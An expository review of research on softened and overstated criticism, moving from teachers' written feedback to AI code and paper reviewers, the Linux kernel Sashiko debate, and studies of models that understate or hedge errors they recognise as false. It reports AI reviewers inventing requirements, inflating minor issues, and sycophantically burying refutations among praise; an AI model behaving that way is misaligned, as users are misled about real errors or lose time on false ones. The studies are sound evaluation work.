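Teachers soften their comments for much the same reasons as referees. *Sugaring the pill* (Hyland and Hyland, 2001) analyzed the written feedback that two teachers gave to students of English as a second language over a whole course. Praise was the most common type of comment, but the teachers often used it to soften a criticism or suggestion. They also hedged, asked questions and presented criticisms as their personal views.

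Hyland and Hyland found cases in which students failed to understand a comment because it was too indirect. Lazar and Ryder, in *Speaking the same language*, specify that the students were unsure whether they had to act on the comment at all. These cases show that softening can hide a demand, but the study followed only six students, too few to estimate how often this happens.

*Feedback on Feedback* (Treglia, 2008) gives the clearest accounts of how students reason about hedges. Treglia interviewed 14 students from two first-year writing classes at an American community college and classified the 385 comments their teachers wrote on two assignments. About 53 percent of the comments were directives, 15 percent were softened, and most of the rest were praise.

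One teacher wrote, "maybe you need to add a second quote here". The student, Yvette, told Treglia that "maybe" meant she didn't have to. She compared it with another comment, "This is an incomplete quote", which she took to mean she had done something wrong. Ken, who preferred blunt comments, said that if his teacher wrote "maybe", he might leave the passage as it was. But when Juan's teacher wrote, "I'm not sure that you are on the subject here", he concluded that he was off the topic, since she hadn't said he was right.

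Yvette's reading was reasonable. Her teacher wrote both plain and tentative comments, so a tentative one could signal that a change was optional, and a second quotation may really have been optional. If a teacher hedges nearly everything, students can't use "maybe" to tell options from errors. By Treglia's account, Hyland and Hyland's teachers softened 68 percent of their commentary, which could help explain why their students were confused while most of Treglia's were not. Treglia explains some of the reactions in Hyland and Hyland's study differently, saying that so much praise and softening made the students doubt their teachers' sincerity.

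What students say about a comment doesn't always predict what they do with it. Yvette rewrote the passage even though she thought she didn't have to. Treglia reports that softening made no noticeable difference to how much or how well students revised, and the students said they acted on both softened and unsoftened comments.

This is weak evidence against the worry that people ignore softened criticism. The 14 students received only 58 softened comments in total. The teachers also chose which comments to soften. They may have been direct about grammar and tentative about ideas, so the two groups of comments may have dealt with different problems. Students also have a strong incentive to act on any comment from the person who grades them. A programmer who gets 20 comments from a review tool may be quicker to ignore the ones that sound optional.

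A better test would use a single real error, such as the wrong date in the essay on the treaty. The researcher would randomly assign writers to receive either a plain or a softened comment about it, then count how many in each group corrected it. Neither Treglia nor Hyland and Hyland did this, so their studies can show how a softened comment confuses someone, but not how many errors go uncorrected because of it.

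### What students infer from silence

Students also draw conclusions from what a critic leaves out. For *Student perceptions of hidden messages in teacher written feedback*, Hyland (2013) interviewed 24 undergraduates in Hong Kong twice each. Their English teachers corrected their grammar, but the teachers of their main subjects mostly commented on content. Many students concluded that mistakes in English were acceptable in those subjects as long as the meaning was clear. A civil engineering student said that students often used the wrong tense when describing a design, but that the professors commented on units, abbreviations and calculations instead.

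Sometimes the students were right. One biology student reported that a teacher had said outright that their English didn't matter. Hyland studied how the students interpreted the feedback, not what the teachers intended, so he can't say how often the students were wrong. His study shows that readers judge how serious a flaw is by how much attention it gets, though it isn't about hedges.

One of Treglia's students, Bart, made this inference explicitly. He wanted his teacher to mark only the mistakes, because then he would know that everything else was good. He told Treglia that the unmarked parts of his essay were excellent, although his teacher had found its argument one-sided. If a reviewer corrects the passive voice in the treaty essay but skips the date, a student like Bart could conclude that the date is right, even if every comment is accurate.

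### Second-language readers

Much of this evidence concerns people reading feedback in a second language, including all of Hyland and Hyland's students and all 24 in Hong Kong. Hyland declines to claim that his findings apply more widely. Of the 14 people in Treglia's group, four spoke English as a first language and another four had done all their schooling in it.

Softening can confuse people even when their English is strong. Ken, a native speaker born and brought up in the United States, said that he might ignore a "maybe". The French adults who disagreed about what the doctor meant by "possibly" weren't language learners either. Treglia found that the second-language students, including some who had been in the country for only a few years, seemed to appreciate softened comments even more than the native speakers did. She notes that people in many cultures consider directness rude, so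 learners may already know the custom of softening from home.

Learners may lack practice with the particular phrases, and the problem can be worse when the critic is a native speaker. In Paltridge's study, the 43 native speakers of English typically made more indirect requests than the 14 reviewers who had learned it later. One of those 14 said he always found it hard not to sound too harsh. Misunderstanding is probably most likely when a native speaker writes a tactful report to an author who learned English from textbooks.

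These critics were all human, and their readers could draw on what they knew about them. Yvette recognized her teacher's tact partly because she had seen the teacher write "maybe" before. A user may not know whether an AI system hedges out of politeness, doubt or habit.

### The case for softening

Clear criticism does no good if the writer gives up. Treglia interviewed Nancy, a student who was struggling with the class. A tutor had once told her that something she wrote was ridiculous and made no sense, and she said that after a remark like that she no longer understood anything. Comments such as "confused phrasing; doesn't make sense" discouraged her even when they came from a teacher she liked. Another student, Kim, had hated going to a language class where the teacher called his writing very bad. Nine of the 14 students preferred softened comments, three preferred direct ones and two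 didn't mind.

Larger studies give some support to these students. Playfoot, Horry and Pink (2024), in *What's the use of being nice?*, review research in which students were unlikely to use feedback that seemed overly critical and more likely to act on feedback with a positive tone. But they also cite a survey of 566 Australian students, who said that good feedback should be clear and unambiguous. Students seem to want both a positive tone and clarity, and studies that examine only one can't show which matters more.

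Playfoot, Horry and Pink had students rate real comments on several qualities, including clarity, tone and encouragement, and say whether they would use each comment if it were about their own work. That question is closer to what writers do with feedback than asking what they like, though people don't always do what they intend. The researchers also warn that the feedback students prefer won't necessarily improve their work. A gushing comment, for example, may please a student but contain nothing to act on.

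Treglia's results need similar caution because she used "mitigation" for several different things. Of the 58 softened comments, 21 contained a hedging word, 17 were questions, 12 paired a criticism with praise or a suggestion, and eight gave the criticism as a personal response. She even counted "please" as a hedging word, though it casts no doubt on the criticism. Anthony, one of the students who liked softened comments, gave the example of a professor who would say his work was good but he should have done it another way, which is praise followed by a plain correction. So the nine students who preferred mitigation weren't necessarily asking their teachers to sound unsure about errors.

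Treglia thinks the three who preferred directness saw revision too rigidly, as a matter of right and wrong. She has a point about developing an argument, where a writer often has several good options. But some criticisms are a matter of right and wrong. If Ken had written that Germany and the Allied powers signed the treaty in 1918, he would have been right to want his teacher to give him the correct year.

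### Being kind without hiding the error

Like the good review comment in Google's guide, a teacher's comment can be gentle and still make the mistake clear. Nancy's teacher praised her for improving but said she still needed guidance "in correct English translation". Nancy said this made her feel good and want to continue.

A reviewer of the treaty essay could write: "You describe the signing vividly. The year is wrong, though; it should be 1919. I'd also use the active voice in that sentence, but that's up to you." Treglia's students liked having choices, and this comment offers one about the active voice while making clear that the date must be corrected.

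Sometimes a critic can also let the writer choose how to correct an error. The programmer has to change the divisor, but could use either `len(x[-n:])` or `min(n, len(x))`. Both give the right average, so the reviewer can leave the choice to the programmer without suggesting that the original line was acceptable.

Presenting a criticism as a personal response suits points that depend on the reader, such as clarity, but not factual errors. Nancy would rather have read "this is not very clear to me" than "this doesn't make sense". The gentler version may also be more accurate, because a passage can be clear to one reader and not to another. A wrong date is wrong for every reader, so feedback needs to state the error plainly.

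Even people trying to avoid this problem can cause it. In an exercise Lazar and Ryder ran on the language of feedback, university staff discussed how to correct students without hedging. They thought "I am curious …" would work for pointing out that something was missing. It sounds friendly, but a student could easily take it for interest in the topic and never realize that the essay has a gap. "The essay doesn't say why Germany signed; I'd be curious to read your explanation" is equally friendly and names what is missing.

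None of these studies compared a warm but plain comment with a hedged one about the same error, so the advantage of the plain comment is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for errors that anyone can check, since Nancy and Anthony both responded well to praise followed by a clear correction. It is less safe for expert judgments, such as whether an essay needs a stronger counterexample, because the teacher may be unsure and should then say so.

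## How often do AI reviewers state preferences and guesses as defects?

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen of the University of Sydney tested how often language models report errors in correct code. They collected more than 700 small Python tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). For each task, they had one correct program and one with a known bug. They showed the models one program at a time with its written requirement and asked whether the program met it. The models couldn't run the code. Each rejection of a correct program counted as a false alarm.

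Jin and Chen asked the question with three different prompts. The first allowed only "yes" or "no", and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and then, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
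|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (March 2025) | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 120 with the fullest. It also accepted fewer buggy programs with the fullest prompt, but it had accepted only four with the shortest. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy ones it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

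Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, but on all three benchmarks, all five models rejected more correct code with the fullest prompt than with the yes-or-no prompt. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation could not have changed it. The request itself probably made the models stricter. Two of the three steps in the fullest prompt apply only if the answer is "no", which may suggest that the user expects a fault.

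A programmer would see a higher proportion of false alarms than in the experiment, where half of the test programs had bugs. With that mix, 42 percent of GPT-4o's rejections on HumanEval under the fullest prompt were false alarms. If only one program in ten had a bug and the error rates stayed the same, 87 percent would be.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a short requirement can allow several behaviors, so a model may have rejected a correct program because it read the requirement differently. The rates also vary between runs. Jin and Chen give a second set of results for the fullest prompt, as the baseline for a filter that runs the models' proposed fixes. In that set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46 percent of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 25 percent instead of 34, and GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Newer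 models have since replaced all five, so a programmer can't use these figures to judge how often a current AI reviewer raises false alarms.

### What the models complained about

Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code by their main reason.

| Main reason | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or lacks a step | 2,018 | 48.2% |
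| The code breaks a requirement that the model invented | 589 | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as "less than" against "at most" | 553 | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 492 | 11.7% |
| Everything else, including style, speed, rounding and imagined crashes | 538 | 12.8% |

The models' claims about logic often included no example that could disprove them. Such claims are guesses worded as defects. For example, a programmer can't test a claim that the averaging function's logic is wrong unless it comes with a list for which the function supposedly fails.

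Complaints about style were rare, but the experiment gave models little opportunity to mistake preferences for defects. Jin and Chen asked whether the code met a requirement, not whether it was well written. In the fullest prompt they added, "Please ignore any indentation error and lack of type hinting!" (Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of value a function expects.) They also counted only the main reason for each rejection, so a complaint about a variable name would not be counted if the model put more weight on a supposed logic error.

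Some of the invented requirements may be preferences. Suppose a model rejects the averaging function for not checking that the readings are numbers, although nobody asked for such a check. The remark would be a reasonable suggestion if it were worded as "I would also check that the readings are numbers", so the model has overstated a preference. Jin and Chen didn't count such cases separately, so their experiment is good evidence that these models stated false claims as defects, but it doesn't show how often they stated preferences as defects.

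A model's verdict could also be harsher than its reasons. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. It found 61 contradictions in its own answers, and in 93 percent of them it had rejected the code and then explained why the code was acceptable. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 contradictions, and in 88 percent of them it had accepted the code and then described faults in it.

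When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 91 to 100 percent of their explanations matched the known symptom, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 38 to 75 percent matched the known type of bug. The bug-type measure may be too strict. In one example, a function that should count the digits of a number stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0. Jin and Chen treat this as a misdiagnosis because the model called the fault missing logic rather than a wrong value, but a programmer could have fixed the bug from the explanation.

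### Criticisms of scientific papers

Reviewing a scientific paper requires more judgments than checking a short program against a requirement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2 (December 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025). The AI reviewers could search the web and open each paper's figures, supplements and code, but they could raise at most five points per paper.

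For each criticism, a scientist from a related field first judged whether the main point was correct and clear. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. A score of 2 meant acting on the criticism would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 meant it concerned a small matter such as a typo or style, and 0 meant the reviewer should have left it out. If the criticism scored at least 1, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 and has enough evidence.

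The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table shows averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
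| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The scientists judged 14 to 18 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms to be incorrect or unclear, compared with about 8 percent of the best human reviewer's. But specialists often disagree about what is incorrect. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms, which came from both humans and AI. At least one of them called 165 of these incorrect, but both did so for only 36. Two specialists would therefore probably both reject a much smaller share of the criticisms than the table suggests. Some expert judgments also don't fit a yes-or-no rating. One scientist wrote that a point from GPT-5.2 was worth discussing but that they "wouldn't say it is correct or incorrect".

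The AI reviewers scored higher on significance than the best human reviewer. Their limit of five points may have helped them here, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine points each, so they had room to add small corrections after their main objections.

### Minor problems presented as serious ones

These high scores can be consistent with the finding that AI reviewers inflate minor issues, because the scientists rated how much each problem mattered, not how serious the reviewer made it sound. A reviewer could get the same score whether it called a typo a small slip or a grave flaw. The evidence of inflation comes from optional comments the scientists added to their ratings.

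Kim and colleagues found 260 comments that described a weakness of an AI reviewer. In 54, the scientist complained that the AI had ignored the field's norms. Another 46 were about demands that were too harsh, unrealistic or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about something the AI had called missing that was already in the paper. Because the comments were optional, the counts show which complaints were common but not what share of AI criticisms had these problems.

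For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. GPT-5.2 had held the paper to a convention that its authors hadn't adopted. A reviewer who thinks physicists should share more could present that as an opinion about the field rather than a defect in one paper.

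It's less clear who was right about a paper on farming and biodiversity. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the authors made global projections from weak statistical models, in which the main factors explained only 5 to 36 percent of the variation. The scientist replied that the AI "does not understand how hard ecology is" and called 36 percent impressive. That doesn't answer the objection to the model that explained 5 percent, and the authors had admitted that their models didn't fully fit the assumptions behind them. Claude may have exaggerated the problem and still been right to raise it. Another scientist made that distinction, writing "It is harsh, but correct" about GPT-5.2's objection to a "universal" relationship in a paper on bacteria.

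These disputes are about severity, which takes expert judgment to assess. When two scientists rated the significance of the same criticism, they agreed only 60 percent of the time, so another specialist might have found some of these criticisms fair.

Claims that something is missing are easier to settle. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The scientist replied that lines 489 to 496 described the correction, and anyone with the paper could confirm this. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers make this mistake because they have to summarize material that is too long to hold at once, and lose details when they do.

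### Newer models and AI judges

The scientists spent 469 hours on their ratings. To test newer models without repeating that work, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026, to apply the same three ratings. On significance, each model agreed with the paper's main scientist 54 to 57 percent of the time, almost as often as a second scientist did. But the models agreed with one another 85 to 89 percent of the time.

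AI reviewers tend to raise the same points. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different AI reviewers, about 21 percent of the pairs made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with about 3 percent for different human reviewers. If a user asks a second model whether a criticism is serious, its agreement may therefore add little.

AI judges can also be too quick to dismiss a criticism. Kim and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's disagreements with the scientists and found that it had misjudged the significance of 56 valid criticisms. It had also rejected 41 criticisms that both scientists accepted, and accepted 13 that both rejected. In one case, a human reviewer had asked the authors to state the number of subjects consistently in every analysis. GPT-5.4 called the criticism incorrect because the paper usually gave the numbers, even though it did not always do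 so.

Kim and colleagues then used an AI judge in a benchmark for AI reviewers. The judge rated 89 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the scientists had rated only 60 percent that way. The two figures were 75 and 53 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark covers 78 papers instead of 82, but this small difference is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues warn against relying on these scores when the judge and the reviewer belong to the same model family.

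The benchmark therefore can't show whether newer reviewers are better. GPT-5.4 scored 94 percent, higher than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71 percent, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5. The scores also don't measure whether a reviewer makes a small problem sound serious.

### Style and dialect in ordinary prose

Neither study covers ordinary prose, where criticism can depend more on taste. The complaint about grammar checkers on the Canadian language site suggests that writing assistants also overstate preferences, but it doesn't include a rate. The rates for code and scientific papers don't apply to ordinary prose, because programs have requirements to meet and scientific reviewers mainly criticize content.

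A researcher could measure how often an assistant presents preferences as errors by giving it sentences that contain no errors, such as "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in the Hall of Mirrors in 1919." If the assistant labels the passive an error, it has overstated a preference. The test could also include sentences in dialect. "She's after finishing her essay" is grammatical in Irish English, where it means that she has just finished it, so an assistant shouldn't label it an error when the writer is using that dialect. The researcher would also have to record which changes writers accept, to see whether they accept more when the changes are labeled "error" than when they are labeled "suggestion".

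### The Linux kernel debate

Wrong or trivial criticism wastes time even when nobody acts on it. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began arguing about this in March 2026. Contributors to the kernel email proposed changes, called patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced an AI reviewer that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to comment on every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list. When he tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, it found 53 percent. He had no such figure for false alarms. After reading some of its reviews, he judged it "rarely dead wrong", but said the reviews could include nitpicks or too many low-value points.

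Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains memory-management code, replied the next day in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026). He called the tool noisy and sometimes very confused, but said it had also found bugs in his own patches that he planned to fix. He objected more strongly when Andrew Morton, who collects the memory-management patches, said he wouldn't apply any until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question in Sashiko's reviews.

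Morton defended the rule with a count of replies. Patch authors had agreed in 22 cases that their patch needed changes, and had said in only two that it didn't. Stoakes answered that a whole review counted as a success in these figures if a single comment in it was right. He estimated that about half of the individual comments were valid. Both accounts can be true, because if each comment has an even chance of being valid, 94 percent of reviews with four comments will contain at least one valid comment.

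In April, Matthew Brost gave a similar estimate for the kernel's graphics code, putting Sashiko's "batting average" at about .500 in an email quoted by Morton (2026). Both estimates are impressions, and Stoakes gave his only a week after the announcement, while Gushchin was still changing the tool. They may not describe later versions.

Some of Sashiko's unwelcome comments were false, and others were correct but unimportant. In an exchange with Stoakes, Gushchin said many of the issues were real but "subjectively are not worth our time". He added that developers in one part of the kernel accept things that others consider bad practice. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with reviewers who didn't know a field's norms. Stoakes thought Gushchin was exaggerating how subjective this was. He wanted maintainers to use Sashiko as an aid and consider only the bugs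 it rated critical or high, which would save time if the tool rated severity well.

Gushchin believed that an earlier set of prompts, written to avoid false positives, missed real issues as a result, though he admitted he had no hard data. He expected Stoakes to prefer a tool that misses more bugs but is always right about those it reports. Gushchin himself found the idea of a system that caught every bug "pretty attractive", even with a false positive rate of, say, 20 percent. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that.

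Readers of LWN, a news site about Linux, had a similar debate. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) pointed out that human maintainers have false positives too: "we just call them questions instead". A reviewer who writes "Does this work for short lists?" is asking the programmer to check something, while one who writes "This fails for short lists" is wrong if the function works. Kim and colleagues print two criticisms of one paper that differ in a similar way. The human reviewer asks whether the authors would advise using certain other methods, while the AI reviewer calls an omission "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail".

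But a question also takes time to answer. Morton's rule would have turned each of Sashiko's questions into a required task, however tentative its wording. Another commenter, pm215, argued that answering a maintainer's mistaken question teaches the maintainer something, while a false positive from a tool is "pure loss". pbonzini disagreed, because a mistaken report can reveal code that needs an explanatory comment.

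pm215 also recalled an article by the developers of Coverity, an older program that searches code for bugs. They tried to keep false positives below 20 percent and considered anything above 30 percent bad. If there were too many, users would stop paying attention and probably ignore real bugs as well. Sashiko was well above that limit if Stoakes's estimate was right. pbonzini thought developers could tolerate a higher rate from a tool that can look up related code and understand variable names, and said it had found six things worth changing in one of his own sets of patches.

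The argument so far depends on developers recognizing false alarms and leaving the code alone. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, doubted that they always do and worried about "overly convincing false positives". A tool that catches half of the bugs doesn't improve the code if developers introduce twice as many while following its other comments. Suppose the programmer has already corrected the divisor, and a reviewer confidently claims that the averaging function crashes on short lists. The programmer might add a line that returns 0 for those lists, which would replace correct averages with wrong ones.

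A commenter called Paf thought the worry was overblown. Paf had yet to see a firm bug report from Sashiko turn out to be wrong, and found its less certain comments to be of lower quality. This is consistent with Stoakes's estimate, which covered all comments, including the tentative ones. Paf gave no count, but if this experience is typical, developers can trust Sashiko's firm claims more than its tentative ones.

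Another user described a mild version of what iabervon feared. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, wrote that the tool found an obvious mistake but proposed confusing solutions, "which I allowed to confuse me". He often learned something by working out why a false positive was wrong, but he understood that someone in a hurry might see only the downside.

Newcomers are most at risk because they know the least about which comments to reject. Stoakes imagined a new engineer who repeatedly rewrites a patch to satisfy comments that Sashiko has made up, until human reviewers have to tell the engineer to stop.

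## Do AI systems soften or downgrade real errors?

An AI reviewer that reports imaginary errors can also let real ones through. Suppose a student asks a model for feedback on the treaty essay, revises it, and hands in a final version that still wrongly gives the year as 1918. The model may have missed the error, noticed it but not mentioned it, or understated it by writing only "you may want to revisit the date".

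The student ends up with the wrong date in each case, but the remedies differ. A model that misses errors needs more knowledge or a more careful search. If a model finds errors but leaves them out, telling it that the user wants a complete list may be enough. Better detection won't help a model that understates the errors it finds.

Most studies measure only whether a review mentions each known error. They can't distinguish an error the model detected but left out from one it missed, because neither appears in the review. They also count an understated error as a success if the model identified the right problem, so a model could score 100 percent while presenting every error as a matter of taste.

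### How to test for understated defects

A researcher who wants to isolate understated defects has to find out how the model judges an error when it isn't talking to the author. One way is to do the following:

1. Plant a checkable error in a piece of work, for example by changing 1919 to 1918, and keep the original.
2. Show the model the sentence in a separate conversation, without saying who wrote it, and ask whether it is true. Repeat this several times and keep only the errors that the model rejects every time.
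3. In a new conversation, present the whole essay as the user's own work and ask for feedback.
4. Have graders sort the feedback on each error into "not mentioned", "presented as optional" and "presented as an error".
5. Ask for feedback again, but say that a stranger wrote the essay, and compare the wording.

The neutral question tests whether uncertainty explains the soft wording. "You may want to check the date" is a reasonable comment if the model can't tell when the treaty was signed, but not if it calls 1918 false every time it is asked a neutral question. If the model also suggests checking the date in the original essay, where the date is right, the comment is a habit and not a sign that it found the error.

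This design can't fully separate errors the model missed from errors it noticed but left out. A model may recognize a wrong date in a single sentence and still overlook it in a long essay. The researcher could ask the model to list every error before it writes the feedback, and then check which ones the feedback omits. But asking for a list may make the model search harder than it normally would.

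Researchers already use the neutral question in studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines how models respond to false claims such as "18 − 12 = 5". It includes only cases where the model answers a neutral prompt correctly, so that errors caused by a lack of knowledge aren't counted as sycophancy.

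### Models that know a statement is false

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) comes close to this design, although it doesn't involve feedback on submitted work. It covers seven models and five languages, using false statements from an academic multiple-choice test. One prompt is a direct question about whether a statement is true. In the others, a student or professor repeats the statement and asks for search terms or papers about it.

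The models refuted false statements outright less often when they came inside a request. The models objected in some way in 65.3 percent of their responses to requests, but they typically said plainly that the statement was wrong in fewer than half of those responses. In the rest, they used indirect phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4 percent of all responses to requests, the models mixed objections with praise or agreement, and most models tended to put the agreement first.

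These figures don't measure how often models understate errors. The users had asked for reading suggestions, so a brief aside about the error may have seemed more fitting than a verdict. The "indirect" category also includes contrasts such as "on the contrary", which make the disagreement clear. Because the study compares overall rates, some of the gentle responses may concern statements the model was unsure about even when asked directly.

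The study also tested whether readers notice, by having 300 people rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only responses with an explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the false statements inaccurate 46.7 percent of the time after an explicit refutation, but only 28.7 percent after an indirect objection. Chinese speakers' ratings fell significantly only when the response began with agreement and then objected indirectly. With three languages and four types of response, each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between languages may not be reliable.

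Even the explicit refutations failed more than half the time. The models' responses to requests averaged 47 lines, and the objection took up only two or three of those lines. A plain correction can therefore fail if it is only a small part of a long response.

### An audit with 145 planted errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured only whether models detected errors. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, then had two vision-language models review them. In one example, the abstract gave a 2.5-fold speed-up, but the results still gave 2.25. In another, the text described accuracy as falling as a model grew deeper, although the tables showed it rising. Each paper still contained the evidence against its errors, so a careful reader could find them without outside knowledge.

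Alharbi counted an error as detected only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. The models detected 12.1 percent of the errors under an ordinary review prompt, and 22.2 percent when Alharbi also instructed them to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and the descriptions of figures against the figures.

| Model and material | Ordinary prompt | Told to verify |
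|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Under the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large found about 70 percent of the invalid statistical claims, such as a claim that a result was significant when the reported p-value was 0.08 (researchers usually require less than 0.05). Neither model found any of the reversed trends. Giving the models the figures made detection worse.

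Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage, because it also proposed the errors and judged which ones the reviews detected. Alharbi checked 63 of its judgments and reports 92.1 percent agreement, which makes serious bias in the judging less likely but doesn't show whether proposing the errors helped it. Both models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

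### What the gain from verification means

Without the instruction, the models may have missed errors rather than found them and left them out, because the instruction told them which parts of the paper to compare. If a model compared the abstract with the table only when instructed to, then without the instruction it had no error to leave out. So although 12.1 is only 55 percent of 22.2, this doesn't show that the models left out almost half of the errors they had found.

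Alternatively, a model may have noticed the two speed-up figures, thought the difference too small for a general review, and reported it once the user asked for such things. Alharbi's counts fit both explanations. The search explanation seems more likely because the instruction mostly describes where to search, but only a record of what the models noticed under the ordinary prompt could settle the question.

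The 78 percent of errors that the models still missed are just as ambiguous. The models may have been unable to recognize some of them, but might have recognized others if asked directly, "The abstract gives 2.5 and the table gives 2.25. Is one of them wrong?" Alharbi didn't ask about each error this way, so the models may have been able to recognize more than 22.2 percent.

He also didn't score how the reviews worded a problem, so a review that called the speed-up figures "a small inconsistency the authors may wish to tidy" would have counted as a detection. He used the verification instruction only on papers with planted errors, so the results don't show how many false alarms it caused. False alarms are a concern because, in Jin and Chen's experiment with code, the most detailed prompt made all five models reject more correct programs.

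### Missing methods marked as poor presentation

A reviewer can also downgrade an error by putting it under the wrong heading. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* by damaging 508 accepted conference papers. One kind of damage removed details of the method. In one example, the original named the dataset, its nine programming languages and the sizes of three models, while the damaged version mentioned only "a diverse dataset" and "a range of model architectures".

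GPT-4o then scored the original and damaged papers from 1 to 4 on contribution, soundness and presentation. Removing details of the method should lower the soundness score, but the presentation score fell significantly and the soundness score didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes treats missing methods as a presentation problem. An author told that the writing is unclear might polish the sentences without restoring the missing details.

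However, the average change in the presentation score was tiny, rounding to 0.00, so the model gave most damaged papers about the same score as before. Treating the damage as a presentation problem isn't entirely wrong, because the researchers' definition of presentation includes whether a reader can tell "what was done and why". The clearer mistake is that the soundness score hardly changed.

The study's sample review shows the mislabeling more clearly than the averages do. For the damaged version of the paper, the model lowered the soundness score from 4 to 3 and the presentation score from 3 to 2. It explained the soundness score by saying that some of the mathematics might not be clear to all readers, which is a complaint about presentation. A review can therefore lower the right score but give an explanation that leads the author to fix something else. A wrong score can also mislead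 whoever reads the review next. In the same study, a model that combined several reviews gave too much weight to a planted "strong reject".

### Strict and lenient marks

People who check an AI's feedback may catch some of these errors, but not all kinds equally. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested FeedbackWriter in an economics course with 354 students. For each item in the grading rubric, the system marked the student's essay "satisfied" or "missing" and drafted a comment. Teaching assistants could accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

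The assistants corrected 11.3 percent of the AI's marks and kept the rest. In interviews, they said the AI tended to be too strict and that they preferred this. If the AI marked something missing, they could look for it in the essay and overrule the AI if it was there, but they had no reason to look if the AI wrongly marked it "satisfied." One assistant said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

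The assistants' reports don't include the lenient marks they overlooked. A comparison with an expert's marks suggests they may have overlooked some. When an expert independently marked 60 of the essays, the marks from the same method differed from the expert's on 15.4 percent of the rubric items, more than the 11.3 percent that the assistants corrected. The two figures come from different people and different sets of essays, so the difference between them can't measure how many wrong marks the assistants missed.

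Lu and colleagues suggest making such systems stricter if there has to be a trade-off. That makes sense when a trained assistant checks every mark against a detailed rubric. But a student working alone may not know enough to overrule an overly strict mark, and the Linux developers' complaints show that even experts tire of false alarms.

FeedbackWriter's comments could also obscure an error that the system had identified when marking the essay. The researchers had instructed the AI not to give away answers, so it often asked guiding questions. One student had called two goods "substitutes", while the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". A student that close to the right answer might read a general question about the topic and think the essay already met the requirement. An assistant therefore added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

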